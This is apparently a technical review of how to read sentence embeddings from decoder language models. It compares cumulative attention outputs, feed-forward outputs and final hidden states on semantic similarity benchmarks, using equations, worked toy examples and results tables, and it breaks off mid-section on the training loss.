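# Where a decoder language model best carries sentence meaning: attention outputs, feed-forward outputs or final hidden states

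## The parts of a decoder and how sentence vectors are tested

A sentence embedding, or sentence vector, is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions, and semantic search and text clustering depend on this. For years, most sentence vectors came from encoder models such as BERT, which process a sentence in both directions. More recently, researchers have turned to decoder language models, the kind behind today's chatbots. A decoder processes text from left to right and is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

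A decoder produces a vector for every token at every layer, but it isn't trained to make any one of them represent the whole sentence. Getting a sentence vector therefore requires choosing a read-out point, the place in the model to take it from. The usual choice is the final hidden state, which is a token's vector after the last layer. The model computes this vector by adding the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts to the token's input embedding. The sum of the attention outputs and the sum of the feed-forward outputs can therefore also serve as read-out points, and the three score differently against human judgement. All three are training-free, meaning they use the internal vectors of a pretrained model without changing its weights.

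### One token, one layer

A decoder has $L$ layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. The hidden state of token $n$ after layer $l$, written $h_{l,n}$, is a row of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Before the first layer, $h_{0,n}$ is the embedding that the model looks up for the token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps of a layer in nearly the following form. This is the "pre-norm" design, which *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls standard in modern models.

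The layer starts by making a rescaled copy of the hidden state. Many recent models use root-mean-square normalisation for this:

$$u_n = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1,n}), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $x$, so the square root is roughly the typical size of an entry. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The learned vector $\gamma$ scales each coordinate separately, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Only the normalized copy $u_n$ enters the sublayer, and normalization leaves the hidden state unchanged.

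Attention consists of $H$ heads that work in parallel, each of width $d_h = d/H$. A head multiplies $u_n$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_n = u_n W_Q, \qquad k_n = u_n W_K, \qquad v_n = u_n W_V$$

The query of token $n$ and the key of token $j$ together fix how much weight token $n$ gives to token $j$:

$$\alpha_{n,j} = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le n}\exp(q_n \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

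The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes a token's weights add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing with the width of the head. The sum stops at $n$ because a decoder applies a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens to its left.

The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions. The layer joins the results of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

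$$z_n = \sum_{j \le n}\alpha_{n,j}\,v_j, \qquad a_{l,n} = [z_n^{1};\dots;z_n^{H}]\,W_O$$

The superscripts number the heads. The vector $a_{l,n}$ is the attention output, and the layer adds it to the hidden state. Next comes the feed-forward sublayer, which normalises the new total, widens it with a matrix $W_1$ (typically to four times $d$), applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$, and narrows it again with a matrix $W_2$:

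$$f_{l,n} = \phi\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1,n}+a_{l,n})\,W_1\big)\,W_2$$

LLaMA and Qwen models add a gating matrix here, which makes no difference to the argument. A second addition completes the layer:

$$h_{l,n} = h_{l-1,n} + a_{l,n} + f_{l,n}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. They also showed that joining the heads' outputs and multiplying by $W_O$ is equivalent to splitting $W_O$ into one block per head and summing the heads' separate contributions. The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately, so content passes from one token to another only through attention, which matters a good deal for sentence vectors.

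### Unrolling the layers

Drop the token index and apply the last equation twice. The first layer gives $h_1 = h_0 + a_1 + f_1$. The second gives $h_2 = h_1 + a_2 + f_2$, which is $h_0 + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2$. Carry on to layer $L$ and collect the terms by kind:

$$h_L = h_0 + A_L + F_L, \qquad A_L = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l, \qquad F_L = \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l$$

$A_L$ is the cumulative attention output and $F_L$ the cumulative feed-forward output. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the final hidden state this way in *DySem*, a method for scoring sentence similarity, to compare $h_L$, $A_L$ and $F_L$ as sources for the sentence vector.

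A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a model with two layers, three dimensions and one attention head, and let $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged. The token of interest is the second in its text and starts at $h_0 = (1, 0, 2)$. In layer 1 the earlier token has the value vector $(2, 1, 0)$ and our token has $(0, 1, 0)$. If the attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the attention output is $0.25\,(2,1,0) + 0.75\,(0,1,0) = (0.5, 1, 0)$. With made-up outputs for the other three sublayers, the stream runs like this:

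| Step | Added vector | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (1, 0, 2) |
| Attention, layer 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1.5, 1, 2) |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | (−1, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 3) |
| Attention, layer 2 | (0, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5, 3) |

The two attention rows sum to $A_2 = (0.5, 2, -0.5)$, and the two feed-forward rows sum to $F_2 = (1, -0.5, 1.5)$. Adding both to the embedding gives $(2.5, 1.5, 3)$, which is the last running total.

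### Limits of the identity

The equation is exact for the stream as it leaves the last layer, but a model normalises that total once more before it predicts a token. Normalising the parts separately and adding them does not generally give the same result as normalising their sum. In the toy case, with every entry of $\gamma$ set to 1, the normalised total is about $(1.04, 0.62, 1.24)$, while the three separately normalised parts add up to $(2.11, 1.17, 2.53)$. The parts do add up to the normalised total if each is divided by the size of the whole, here 2.42. Zheng and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for clarity, and Elhage and colleagues set it aside on the grounds that, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The common scaling factor does not affect a comparison of directions, but the learned stretch $\gamma$ does, so an experimenter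 has to state whether the vector was read before or after the final normalisation.

A more serious limit is that $A_L$ sums only attention outputs, but most of what attention writes depends on earlier feed-forward outputs. In the toy case, the second attention sublayer reads $h_1 = (0.5, 1.5, 3)$, which already includes $f_1$, so without $f_1$, $a_2$ would be different. The value vectors that a head collects from earlier tokens also depend on everything that both kinds of sublayer have already written at those tokens. A close match between $A_L$ and human judgement therefore shows that meaning is easy to read from $A_L$, but not which parts of the model produced it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons erase what other layers have written by writing its negative. If a feed-forward sublayer erases something that attention wrote, that information remains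 in $A_L$ but is no longer in the total.

The identity also depends on the design of the model. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, according to *Peri-LN* (2025), normalise the output of each sublayer as well as its input. The sum survives there, provided that $a$ and $f$ are the vectors after the extra step. Attention Residuals, the design that Chen and colleagues propose, is a bigger departure. They object to the plain sum because it gives every sublayer output the same weight of 1, so that the hidden state grows with depth and each layer's share of it thins out. Their replacement is a weighted mixture, which Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, writes as

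$$h_t = \sum_{i<t}\alpha_{t,i}\,o_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(q_t \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_0$ is the embedding, $o_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, $t$ marks the place in the network that reads the mixture, and $q_t$ is a learned vector for that place. Softmax is the same exponentiate-and-divide step that attention uses over tokens, only here it runs over depth. One could still split the last mixture into an attention part and a feed-forward part, but each output would carry its own weight, and the weights change from token to token. The unweighted $A_L$ is no longer a component of anything that the model computes.

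Large models already use this mechanism. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, keeps ordinary addition inside each block and mixes the block totals with learned weights, as Su describes. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July 2026, according to Raschka in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same mechanism and blocks of four layers. Another approach, which began with hyper-connections and continued in *mHC* (2025), widens the single stream into several parallel ones that exchange content through learned matrices. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) has four streams. Most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out. Zheng and colleagues compare the three read-out points in LLaMA, Qwen and Phi models, which all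 keep the plain sum.

### From token vectors to a sentence vector

The equations give one vector per token, and pooling reduces a sentence's token vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them all, while last-token pooling keeps only the last. Both can be applied at any of the three read-out points. Because averaging is linear, the averaged $h_0$, $A_L$ and $F_L$ still add up to the averaged $h_L$.

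Both choices have a weakness under a causal mask. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with averaging using the sentences "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The vectors for the first three words are identical because later words can't affect them, so the average overstates the similarity. The paper also reports this pattern in real test data. In one example pair, the best thing to do is to know your stuff in one sentence and to overcome the fussiness in the other. Human raters gave the pair 0 out of 5 for similarity.

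The last token can in principle gather content from the whole sentence. It is fragile, though. In a test on synthetic sentences with Mistral-7B, last-token pooling did well until Springer and colleagues appended one random token to each sentence, at which point it failed. Their own remedy is to feed the sentence in twice and average over the second copy, whose early tokens can draw on the complete first copy. A cheaper compromise, which Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, use for comparing languages, weights each token by its position:

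$$e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t h_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $h_t$ is the vector of the token at position $t$. In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Most of the training-free work of recent years takes another route and makes the last token a better place to look. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, wrap the sentence in a template that they call PromptEOL, for "explicit one word limitation":

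> This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

The sentence vector is the hidden state of the last token, the quotation mark that opens the one-word answer. The model predicts a single word for the whole sentence from this vector, so the vector has to hold the gist. Without "in one word" in the prompt, the most likely continuation is often the start of a long explanation. For a sentence about a jockey riding a horse, the vector was closest to a word like "The" without the phrase and to "Equestrian" with it. The colon and the opening quotation mark keep the model from predicting punctuation next.

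The idea for PromptEOL came from a result with BERT. Deleting the full stop after the blank at the end of an earlier BERT template lowered the correlation with human ratings from 73.44 to 33.89. The PromptEOL paper suggests that the full stop had been limiting the answer to one word. In decoders, PromptEOL scores much higher than mean pooling. For LLaMA-2 7B, Zheng and colleagues report an average over seven similarity test sets of 70.11 with PromptEOL and 46.96 with mean pooling, both read from the final hidden state. A comparison of read-out points therefore has to use the same prompt and pooling throughout, because differences in either could also change the scores.

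PromptEOL also simplifies the decomposition. The last token is always the same quotation mark, so its embedding $h_0$ is constant (apart from a position signal in some older models). Everything that distinguishes one sentence from another is therefore in $A_L$ and $F_L$, and all of it reached the last token through attention.

### Scoring against human judgement

To compare two sentence vectors $x$ and $y$, nearly all of this research uses cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

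$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. In the toy example, the dot product of $h_2 = (2.5, 1.5, 3)$ and $A_2 = (0.5, 2, -0.5)$ is $1.25 + 3 - 1.5 = 2.75$. Their lengths are 4.18 and 2.12, so their cosine is 0.31. The cosine between $h_2$ and $F_2$ is 0.80. The numbers are invented, but they show that a partial sum can point in a very different direction from the total.

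The test is semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5, and a model does well if the cosines between its sentence vectors follow those ratings. A 5 means that the two sentences say the same thing, as with a bird bathing in the sink and a birdie washing itself in a water basin. A 3 means that some important information differs or is missing, a 1 means that the sentences share only a topic, and a 0 means that they have nothing in common. For the 2017 evaluation data, Cer, Diab and colleagues (*SemEval-2017 Task 1*, 2017) averaged five ratings per pair from online workers. They also assembled the STS Benchmark (STS-B) from the English data of 2012 to 2017. It has 8,628 pairs from news, image captions and forums, of which 1,379 form the test set. Zheng and colleagues use it together with the five yearly sets from 2012 to 2016 and a set called SICK-R, and papers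 in this field usually report the average over these seven sets.

Ratings and cosines are on different scales, so the usual measure of agreement compares only their order. Spearman correlation ranks the pairs once by human rating and once by model score. With $n$ pairs, no ties, and $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

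Cer and colleagues print a list of pairs that gave the systems of 2017 trouble. Here are five of them with the scores of ECNU, the best system overall that year:

| Pair | Human | ECNU | Human rank | ECNU rank | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cook prepares food / makes food | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Girl in water without / with goggles and cap | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Man carries canoe with dog / dog carries man in canoe | 1.8 | 4.7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
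| A young girl / a young boy with a woman | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Children watch a film / picture day for the boys | 0.2 | 2.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 8)/(5 \times 24) = 0.6$. Papers multiply this by 100 and would report 60. $\rho$ is below 1 entirely because of the pair about the man, the dog and the canoe, which ECNU ranked above the two cooks. The two sentences in that pair share almost all their words. Real test sets contain many tied ratings. In that case, tied pairs share the average of their ranks, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks.

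Pearson correlation on the raw scores, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, is 0.63 for the same five pairs. It was the official measure in 2017, so scores from that period are not exactly comparable with recent ones. With Spearman correlation, a model whose cosines all fall between 0.90 and 0.95 can still score 100 if it puts the pairs in the right order.

STS covers only one use of sentence vectors, and results on it are a poor guide to several others. For that reason, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, built the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, with 58 datasets in eight kinds of task. Classification measures the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the vectors. Clustering measures how well an automatic grouping of the vectors recovers the true categories. Retrieval measures how well the vectors place relevant documents in the top ten results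 for a query, and reranking measures how well they order a short list. Pair classification tests the vectors on identifying duplicates and paraphrases, bitext mining on matching translations, and summarisation on comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. STS is the eighth kind, scored mainly by Spearman correlation on cosine similarity. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and cut the English part to 41 tasks that run much faster. Training-free studies often use a selection. Zhang and colleagues, for example, test on 14 tasks, in proportions close to those of the full benchmark.

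## Attention, feed-forward and hidden-state vectors compared directly

Zheng and colleagues compared the three read-out points directly in May 2026, on ten models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B as both base models and instruct models, which are further trained to follow requests. They tested Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini only as instruct models. For each model, they compared $h_L$, $A_L$ and $F_L$ on seven STS sets, taking all three from the last token of a PromptEOL prompt. The cumulative attention output matched the human ratings best in 61 of the 70 comparisons, the final hidden state in 9 and the cumulative feed-forward output in none.

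Zheng and colleagues name substantial exceptions only for Qwen2.5, where the final hidden state was sometimes better than $A_L$ on STS14, STS15, STS16 and STS-B. In both LLaMA-3.1 models and both Phi models, $A_L$ won on all seven sets. The paper shows the three vectors' scores only in charts, so the margins are approximate, although the count of wins is exact.

Because the embedding is constant under PromptEOL, the 61 wins mean that adding the feed-forward outputs to the attention outputs usually made the match with human ratings worse. Later attention outputs still depend on the feed-forward layers, so the wins don't show that the model could work without them.

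The 70 comparisons are also not independent, because an instruct model inherits most of its weights from its base model, and STS-B draws on the same yearly collections as five of the other sets.

### How DySem scores a pair

DySem chooses a read-out point, and then it also chooses which coordinates of the vectors to compare. The reasoning is that a text keeps its meaning in translation, so coordinates that behave alike in every language are the likeliest to carry meaning. The procedure has six steps:

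1. A translator renders the text $x$ in $m$ languages, at most 12 in the reported runs.
2. The language model reads each version inside the PromptEOL template. The template either stays in English or is itself translated. The last token yields one vector $s^{(\ell)}(x)$ per language $\ell$, which can be $h_L$, $A_L$ or $F_L$. The main results use $A_L$.
3. DySem keeps the coordinates that are positive in every language: $I(x) = \{\,j : s_j^{(\ell)}(x) > 0 \text{ for all } \ell\,\}$.
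4. It ranks these by their mean over the languages and keeps the top 1,024, or all of them if there are fewer. This is the set $S(x)$.
5. For a pair of texts it takes the union, $U(x,y) = S(x) \cup S(y)$.
6. The similarity is the cosine of the two vectors on the coordinates in $U(x,y)$ alone. The values come either from the original text (the "source" vector) or from the average over all its translations (the "mean" vector).

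Here is an invented case with six coordinates, three languages and a limit of two coordinates per text instead of 1,024:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence x, English | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Sentence x, French | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sentence x, Spanish | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Sentence x, mean | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
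| Sentence y, mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

For $x$, coordinates 1, 2 and 4 are positive in all three languages, and of these, 1 and 4 have the highest means. Suppose the same steps give coordinates 1 and 2 for $y$. The union is then 1, 2 and 4, and the cosine of $(0.8, 0.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, -0.2)$ is 0.62. The cosine over all six coordinates would be 0.23.

Most of the difference comes from coordinate 6, which is strongly negative for $x$ in every language. It is as consistent as coordinate 1, but DySem counts only positive entries as active. Zheng and colleagues take this rule from research on individual neurons. In a sum of attention outputs, a large negative entry can carry as much information as a large positive one, so the rule is a heuristic that may suit some vectors better than others.

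The requirement that signs agree often restricts the selection more than the limit of 1,024 coordinates does. In Qwen3 8B with translated prompts and 12 languages, the union contains 675 coordinates on average. No set can be larger than the union it belongs to, so the typical set must be well below the limit. If signs were random and independent, only about one of the 4,096 coordinates would be positive in all 12 languages on average, so translations share much of their sign pattern. Some of that agreement may be unrelated to meaning, because every text ends with the same request for one word, which probably makes all the vectors somewhat similar.

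### Scores on the seven test sets

The table gives average Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, from Zheng and colleagues. PromptEOL represents the final hidden state. AlignedWVA, from Zhang and colleagues, averages the last token's attention outputs over several layers. Both methods use all coordinates of a single English vector.

| Model | PromptEOL | AlignedWVA | DySem, English prompt | DySem, translated prompt |
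|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 70.11 | 77.91 | 78.64 | 78.98 |
| LLaMA-2 7B instruct | 70.74 | 74.20 | 75.38 | 77.16 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 72.70 | 76.25 | 77.11 | 79.82 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B instruct | 73.17 | 76.73 | 79.76 | 81.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.36 | 74.74 | 79.63 | 78.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 72.78 | 71.98 | 79.44 | 78.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.91 | 74.79 | 79.65 | 80.54 |
| Qwen3 8B instruct | 64.75 | 73.99 | 78.82 | 80.16 |
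| Phi-3-mini instruct | 66.74 | 74.91 | 76.84 | 78.51 |
| Phi-3.5-mini instruct | 70.76 | 74.51 | 77.14 | 76.67 |

DySem beats AlignedWVA on every model. For comparison, PromptBERT, a 110-million-parameter encoder trained to produce sentence vectors, averages 78.54 on the same sets. DySem is slower than AlignedWVA, taking 725 seconds with four languages on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 172 for AlignedWVA.

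Choosing coordinates accounts for only a small part of DySem's gain. Three of the 20 DySem scores in the table use source vectors, with translations used only to pick the coordinates. These scores are for both versions of LLaMA-2 7B and the base version of LLaMA-3.1 8B, all with the English prompt, and they beat AlignedWVA by 0.73, 1.18 and 0.86 points. In the other 17, DySem also averages the vectors over translations, and the gains range from 1.07 to 7.46 points. Zheng and colleagues call the choice between source and mean vectors the primary driver of performance. They also found that with source vectors, adding languages hardly changes the scores.

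Averaging over translations could also help hidden states. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, examined PromptEOL vectors from the final hidden state of LLaMA-2 7B, using 1,500 sentences with translations in 18 languages. In 36.2% of cases, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its own translation. A good part of the hidden state therefore reflects language rather than meaning, and averaging over many languages would dilute that part.

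Lin and colleagues remove it more directly. They subtract the average over a sentence's translations from that sentence's vector, find the main directions in what is left, and delete those directions from the hidden state in the later layers. This raised PromptEOL's average score over 208 evaluations in 18 languages from 43.8 to 51.1. DySem's lead over PromptEOL therefore comes partly from using attention outputs and partly from using translations, which can also improve hidden states.

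### Full vectors or selected coordinates

The meaning of the 61 wins depends on whether Zheng and colleagues compared the three vectors in full or only the coordinates that DySem selected from them. They introduce $h_L$, $A_L$ and $F_L$ as alternative inputs to DySem, which suggests that they applied the selection to all three.

In that case the settings could have favoured attention. Zheng and colleagues ranked the candidate languages by how well each one scored with $A_L$, then set the number of languages and the kind of vector separately for each model. They describe no separate development data, so they seem to have made these choices using the seven test sets themselves. Their released code saves the language rankings for reuse and by default tries both prompts, both kinds of vector and six limits on the number of coordinates.

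The number of languages can matter a good deal. With translated prompts and mean vectors, LLaMA-2 7B does best with four languages and gets worse with more, while Qwen3 8B benefits from a larger set. Hidden states might work best with a different number or selection of languages.

The full-vector scores point to the other reading. PromptEOL and AlignedWVA use the same prompt and no translations, so comparing them tests final hidden states against attention outputs. Across the ten models, AlignedWVA scores higher on 61 model-dataset pairs and PromptEOL on 9. All nine are from the two Qwen2.5 models, where PromptEOL scores higher on STS14, STS15, STS16 and STS-B in both models and on STS13 in the instruct model.

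The three-way test produced the same count and, as far as Zheng and colleagues name them, the same exceptions. The most likely explanation is that it used the same runs. The three vectors would then have been compared at full length, and the AlignedWVA column would in effect be the score of $A_L$, since the average of the attention outputs over all layers points in the same direction as their sum and so gives identical cosines. Zheng and colleagues don't state which layers they used in their AlignedWVA runs, so this remains an inference.

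If it is right, the tuning of languages did not affect the three-way result, but the full-vector scores can't independently confirm that result. They do supply the missing margin between two of the three vectors. Averaged over the ten models, attention outputs score 75.00 and final hidden states 70.50. The feed-forward sum has no such column, so only the charts show how far it trails.

The scores for Qwen2.5 show how large the exceptions are:

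| Test set | 7B, hidden state | 7B, attention | Instruct, hidden state | Instruct, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 65.50 | 71.56 | 66.90 | 68.20 |
| STS13 | 79.70 | 80.19 | 78.21 | 77.49 |
| STS14 | 70.62 | 69.61 | 69.38 | 68.47 |
| STS15 | 79.05 | 75.63 | 77.24 | 72.73 |
| STS16 | 78.73 | 78.69 | 76.05 | 75.26 |
| STS-B | 76.44 | 74.45 | 74.65 | 74.35 |
| SICK-R | 70.46 | 73.06 | 67.02 | 67.40 |

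Six of the nine losses are by about a point or less, and one is by 0.04. STS15 is the only dataset where attention outputs lose clearly in both models. The base model is an exception mainly because its hidden state has the highest PromptEOL average of the ten, 74.36, while its attention score is close to the average. In the instruct model, the hidden state is again above average, and the attention score is the lowest of the ten. Zheng and colleagues offer no explanation. The cause can't be a general feature of Qwen models, because attention outputs lead by 5.88 points in the Qwen3 base model and 9.24 in the instruct model.

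### Checks with other prompts, layers and laboratories

Zheng and colleagues repeated the full-vector comparison with two other prompts on the two LLaMA-2 and two Qwen3 models. Pretended CoT puts an instruction to think step by step before the PromptEOL request, and Knowledge adds advice on what a good summary should contain. Attention outputs scored highest in all 56 comparisons, with average margins of 3.13 to 10.30 points. The result therefore does not depend on the PromptEOL wording, although the prompts are closely related and they did not test Qwen2.5 with the new prompts.

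Zhang and colleagues had run both methods themselves in February 2026, on a different selection of tasks. Two of the STS sets and two of the models overlap with those of Zheng and colleagues:

| Model and test set | Zhang: hidden state | Zhang: attention | Zheng: hidden state | Zheng: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, SICK-R | 73.82 | 73.80 | 70.19 | 74.45 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, STS-B | 75.32 | 76.74 | 71.72 | 80.39 |
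| Qwen3 8B, SICK-R | 67.98 | 76.14 | 66.90 | 74.75 |
| Qwen3 8B, STS-B | 67.80 | 77.48 | 73.41 | 76.15 |

On Qwen3 8B, both teams find a clear lead for attention outputs, though on STS-B the lead is 9.68 points in one study and 2.74 in the other. They disagree more on LLaMA-2 7B. Zhang and colleagues found a tie on SICK-R and a lead of 1.42 points on STS-B, while the figures from Zheng and colleagues imply leads of 4.26 points on SICK-R and 8.67 on STS-B. Zheng and colleagues took their PromptEOL scores for this model from an earlier publication instead of running it again. Their attention score on STS-B is also almost four points higher than Zhang and colleagues' score, perhaps because the two teams used different layers.

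The choice of layer also affects hidden states. The PromptEOL results in the large table use the last of LLaMA-2 7B's 32 layers. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the hidden state at layer 27, as several earlier studies did, and tests it on the same seven sets. To try to offset the one-way flow of attention, it also runs each sentence a second time with the words in reverse order and averages the two vectors. The next table compares its average scores for LLaMA-2 7B with those of Zheng and colleagues, with the better of the two DySem variants in the last column.

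| Prompt | Hidden state, last layer | Hidden state, layer 27 | Layer 27, with reversed text | Attention outputs | DySem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 70.11 | 74.88 | 78.69 | 77.91 | 78.98 |
| Pretended CoT | 72.10 | 77.23 | 79.79 | 79.80 | 80.40 |
| Knowledge | 74.53 | 77.14 | 79.85 | 79.70 | 80.68 |

Moving five layers back removes more than half of the gap between hidden states and attention outputs with the first two prompts, and half of it with the third. The remaining gap of about 2.5 to 3 points is probably the fairer estimate for this model, because a user who can choose among internal vectors can also choose an earlier layer. The columns come from two laboratories, so small differences between them may reflect the software rather than the vectors.

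With the reversed text added, hidden states score within a point of DySem on all three prompts, and the method requires two passes through the model instead of one per language. A good method can therefore make up for a weaker read-out point. Nobody appears to have tried the reversed text with attention outputs, which might also benefit.

### The random-dimension control

DySem's high scores depend on which coordinates it selects, not just on using fewer of them. Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing the selected coordinates with 1,024 random ones. These scored lower in all 70 comparisons and averaged 52.70, against 78.24 for DySem with English prompts and 79.04 with translated ones.

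The control is also weak because it doesn't test whether the translations are needed to find good coordinates. An obvious test would compare DySem's coordinates with the 1,024 largest positive entries of the English vector, which can be found without translation. The full attention vector, which averages 75.00, is a better baseline than random coordinates. DySem gains between 3 and 4 points over the full vector, compared with 25 over random coordinates.

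The random score is also strangely low. A random quarter of a vector's coordinates should normally reproduce the full cosine quite well. If the entries are of similar size and there are $d$ of them, the cosine on $k$ random coordinates differs from the full cosine $c$ by a typical error of about

$$\frac{1-c^2}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{d}}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $k = 1{,}024$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the error is about 0.01. An error this small would barely change the ranking of the sentence pairs, so the random coordinates should score close to 75. But LLaMA-2 7B instruct scored 56.02 with random coordinates, compared with 74.20 with all of them. The two Qwen2.5 models scored about 42 with random coordinates, compared with 74.74 and 71.98 with all of them.

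DySem's own results fit badly with one possible explanation, that meaning sits in a few special coordinates that a random draw tends to miss. With translated prompts, scores rise steeply as the limit on coordinates kept per text increases to about 512, and with English prompts they keep rising up to about 1,000. If hundreds of coordinates contribute, a random quarter of the vector will contain many of them.

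A few very large entries could instead make the ranking depend more on the random draw of coordinates than on the sentences, provided that each pair of sentences got its own draw. Suppose that every sentence vector has one entry of 30, the same for all sentences, while the other entries together have length 10 and carry the meaning. Let $c$ now be the cosine of these other entries alone. The full cosine is $0.9 + 0.1c$, which ranks all pairs correctly. A random quarter of the coordinates includes the large entry a quarter of the time. When it does, the cosine is about $0.97 + 0.03c$, and otherwise it is about $c$. A poor match with $c = 0.3$ therefore scores 0.98 if its draw includes the large entry, while a close match with $c = 0.9$ scores only 0.90 if its draw does not.

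Using a single draw for all pairs would avoid this problem, since the large entry would be included for every pair or for none. Zheng and colleagues report only that they sampled the coordinates uniformly, so it is unclear whether they did this. Repeating the control with one fixed draw, and again after removing the largest entries, would show how much of the drop from 75 to 53 is related to meaning.

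### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have repeated the three-way STS test since, on these ten models or on larger ones. The closest evidence covers only parts of the question.

In *FreeRet*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They compared the hidden state before and after each sublayer in the last five layers. Most sublayers barely changed its direction, with cosine similarity above 0.9. After the last feed-forward sublayer, the similarity fell below 0.3 and the hidden state moved towards the vector for the predicted word. Zhu and colleagues therefore skip this sublayer when making embeddings for retrieval.

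Their finding supports the view that feed-forward output can make a sentence vector worse, and it extends to a model four times the size of any in the DySem test. But they removed only one feed-forward output and kept all the earlier ones, whereas $A_L$ leaves out all feed-forward outputs. They also used Qwen2.5 models, where $A_L$ has no clear advantage over the final hidden state. In these models, the last feed-forward output may make the sentence vector worse while the earlier ones improve it.

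*I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a LessWrong forum post, reports experiments on Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B. Its author trained simple classifiers and regressions on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream at each layer. One task was to tell from "An apple" whether the object is edible, and another was to predict how closely related people find two objects. In both models, information about such relations peaked around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33 of 80, most clearly in the attention outputs. These experiments used words and short phrases, not sentences. High accuracy for attention outputs here also would not guarantee a high STS score, because a trained classifier can rely on the most useful directions in a vector, while cosine similarity compares the vectors unchanged.

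## What the final hidden state is trained to carry

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a read-out point works well only if meaning takes up a large part of the vector. Pretraining optimizes the final hidden state for the narrower task of predicting a single token.

### The training loss

A decoder has an output vector $u_x$ for every token $x$ in its vocabulary $V$. To predict what follows position $t$, it multiplies the final hidden state $h_t$ (here after the last normalisation) with each output vector and turns the products into probabilities:

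$$p(x \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{\exp(h_t\cdot u_x)}{\sum_{y\in V}\exp(h_t\cdot u_y)}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, $x_{t+1}$:

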